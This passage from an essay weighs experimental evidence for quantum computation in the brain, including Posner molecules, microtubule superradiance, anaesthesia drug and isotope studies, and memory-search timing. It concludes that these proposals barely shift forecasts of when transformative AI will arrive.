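Fisher estimated how long the spins would last from two frequencies. Magnetic fields from nearby water would turn them about 10³ times a second, but the cluster tumbles 10¹¹ times a second, so those fields mostly cancel out:

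10¹¹ / (10³)² = 10⁵ seconds, or about a day

Later calculations were less favourable. In *Posner qubits*, Player and Hore (2018) included the interactions among the spins and found that entanglement could last at most 37 minutes, and probably much less. *The Biological Qubit* (2022) reports that the cluster lacks the fixed axis of symmetry that the proposal requires. Smaller clusters with four phosphates might keep spins entangled for hundreds of seconds. According to Ma and Wang, nobody has directly observed entangled spins in Posner molecules, in a dish or in an animal.

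In the most direct test in animals, researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in their brains, then reversed the effect by injecting calcium. They compared a form of calcium that has nuclear spin with one that does not, and found no significant difference. If nuclear spins mattered here, the form with spin should have disturbed the process.

Even if Fisher is right about all of this, the result may not be a powerful computer. The six phosphorus spins in one cluster have only 64 possible states, which are easy to simulate, although ten fully entangled clusters would have about 10¹⁸. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the mechanism might alter the rates of some processes in the brain but would hardly provide anything like quantum computing. Engineers have found it hard to compute with phosphorus spins even in hardware they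 design. Adams and Petruccione (2025), in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, note that Bruce Kane proposed a silicon computer based on these spins more than two decades ago and that building a practical one remains a challenge.

### Light from microtubules

Tryptophan, a building block of proteins, glows when ultraviolet light hits it. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that the many tryptophans in a microtubule could share one excitation and emit light together faster than they would separately, a quantum effect called superradiance. They tested this prediction on purified tubulin from pig brains, averaging five solutions for each type of sample. The tryptophans re-emitted 10.6% of the photons they absorbed in single tubulin units and 17.6% in assembled microtubules.

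The rise is consistent with superradiance but does not establish it, because Babcock and colleagues did not measure how fast the light was emitted. The microtubule figure is the average of a lower limit of 15.7% and an upper limit of 19.5%, because the solution scattered light. Their simulations suggest that disorder at body temperature removes most of the speed-up. In a simulated centriole, a structure of 27 microtubules, disorder cut the fastest emission rate from about 3,600 times that of a single tryptophan to about 20 times.

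*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a review that argues for directly measuring quantum coherence in microtubules, overstates the effect by comparing 17.6% with 6.8% for single units. The 6.8% figure includes light absorbed by other parts of the protein, while the 17.6% figure does not. A like-for-like comparison gives an increase of about 1.7-fold rather than 2.6-fold.

*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports other laboratory work, which found that anaesthetics shorten the distance energy travels between tryptophans in microtubules from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 or 5.8. All of these distances are shorter than a single 8-nanometre tubulin unit. Both findings support the claim that biological materials can show quantum effects, but neither involves a computation, and it is unclear where a brain would get enough ultraviolet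 light. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, a May 2026 review of the evidence, calls microtubules an "unresolved photophysical candidate" and treats quantum computation in them as speculative.

### A microtubule drug and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, and anaesthetics work by disrupting those states, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight male rats. Each rat received the anaesthetic isoflurane several times, then an injection of epothilone B, then more isoflurane sessions over about two to three weeks. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright.

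The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug, but every drug session came after every control session. Rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane, and four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance added at most about 40 seconds, which would leave 29 seconds attributable to the drug. However, when they excluded eight outlying measurements, the total difference fell to somewhere between 13 and 43 seconds, so tolerance could explain most or all of it. A parallel group of rats given only dummy injections would have shown how much of the difference was due to tolerance.

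A mouse study, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, had such groups. Twelve mice received a closely related drug, epothilone D, and 12 received salt water. Epothilone D made the mice more sensitive to isoflurane. Half of the treated mice lost the reflex at 0.75% isoflurane, compared with 0.97% for the others. But paclitaxel, which also stabilises microtubules, made 11 mice slightly less sensitive (1.05% against 0.98%).

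*Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, describes the idea as "dramatically confirmed" by a recent mouse study, apparently this one. Ma and Wang also cite a mouse study as a broad replication. The mouse results suggest that microtubule drugs affect anaesthesia, but one drug of the same family had the opposite effect to that reported in rats. Microtubules also carry supplies to synapses, so a drug could change the response to anaesthesia without any unusual quantum effect. The experiments therefore don't support any claim beyond ordinary chemistry.

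### Xenon and lithium isotopes

Isotopes of an element have almost identical chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin, so they offer a more direct test of whether spin matters in the brain. Xenon is an anaesthetic. In 2018 Li and colleagues gave four groups of mice four different isotopes and measured the concentration at which half of them lost the righting reflex. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* gives the results:

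| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% |

The isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent. Mass cannot easily explain this, since the masses of xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ by less than 1%. The finding would be striking if other laboratories replicated it, but *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* still describes it as needing confirmation.

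Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has a longer record of isotope effects. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which lithium-6 and lithium-7 affected rats differently. In one, only lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity that ketamine causes. But the two isotopes acted alike on both enzymes usually thought to explain lithium's effects, and on the channels and transporters that researchers tested. They did differ in how they changed the amount of calcium that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, can store. Nobody has yet tested whether this alters signalling in living neurons, and Delacour and colleagues describe the overall question as "to be determined".

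Lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, so mass could explain why the two isotopes have different effects. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* favours nuclear spin as the explanation, by a process of elimination, but Ma and Wang cite a later chemical study that attributed a similar effect to mass.

If spin is the cause in either case, there is a simpler explanation than quantum computing. Some reactions produce pairs of molecules that each have an unpaired electron, and nearby nuclear spins can change which products the pair forms. *Magnetic field effects in biology* reviews this explanation for both xenon and lithium. If it is correct, both would be good examples of quantum effects in biology, and a program could represent each effect as a change in a reaction rate.

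Kerskens and colleagues reported heartbeat-linked MRI signals in awake people that they interpret as evidence of entanglement. Critics think blood flow and ordinary magnetic interactions could produce the same signals, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

### What a quantum speed-up would look like

If brains had a useful quantum speed-up, people should be unusually good at the tasks where quantum computers have an advantage, most clearly factoring large numbers, simulating molecules and searching. People are very bad at the first two without tools, but this is weak evidence against a speed-up because evolution had little reason to favour either ability. It had more reason to favour search, since animals constantly search their memories and surroundings.

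An ordinary search through N unsorted items takes a number of steps proportional to N, while a quantum search takes about √N. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then decide whether a new digit was among them. Their response times rose in a nearly straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit. Under a square-root law, the sixth digit would have added only about half as much time as the second. Searching a picture for an object defined by two features, such as a red vertical bar, also takes time roughly in proportion to the number of objects. These results show no quantum speed-up in search, where it would be most useful, though they do not rule one out in some process that nobody has timed.

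Some psychologists use quantum mathematics to describe human judgement. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. Quantum theory has convenient formulas for cases where order matters. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) points out that this work does not assume quantum processes in the brain. An ordinary program can reproduce the effect by letting its answer to one question influence its answer to the next.

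### How far to move a forecast

Nobody has shown quantum computation in living brain tissue or found a human task that depends on it. An ordinary computer could, with little computation, reproduce the effects that experiments have reported so far. No human ability seems to require a quantum speed-up, so quantum computation isn't needed to explain any gap between people and machines. The proposals therefore give forecasters almost no reason to expect machine capabilities to arrive later.

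Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that brains compute with entangled states and, if brains do, a 2% chance that transformative AI needs the resulting abilities and ordinary computers cannot provide them another way. The combined chance is 0.02%. If the need for suitable quantum hardware then delayed AI by 30 years, the mean forecast would move about two days later. Penrose's non-computable physics could delay AI much longer or prevent it entirely, so its tiny probability belongs at the far end of the distribution, where it hardly affects the median.

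Someone who raised the two chances to 10% and 20% would add about seven months to their forecast. Justifying that would require much better evidence than current experiments provide, such as a demonstration of entangled spins in living neurons and a task that animals perform worse when researchers disrupt only the entanglement.
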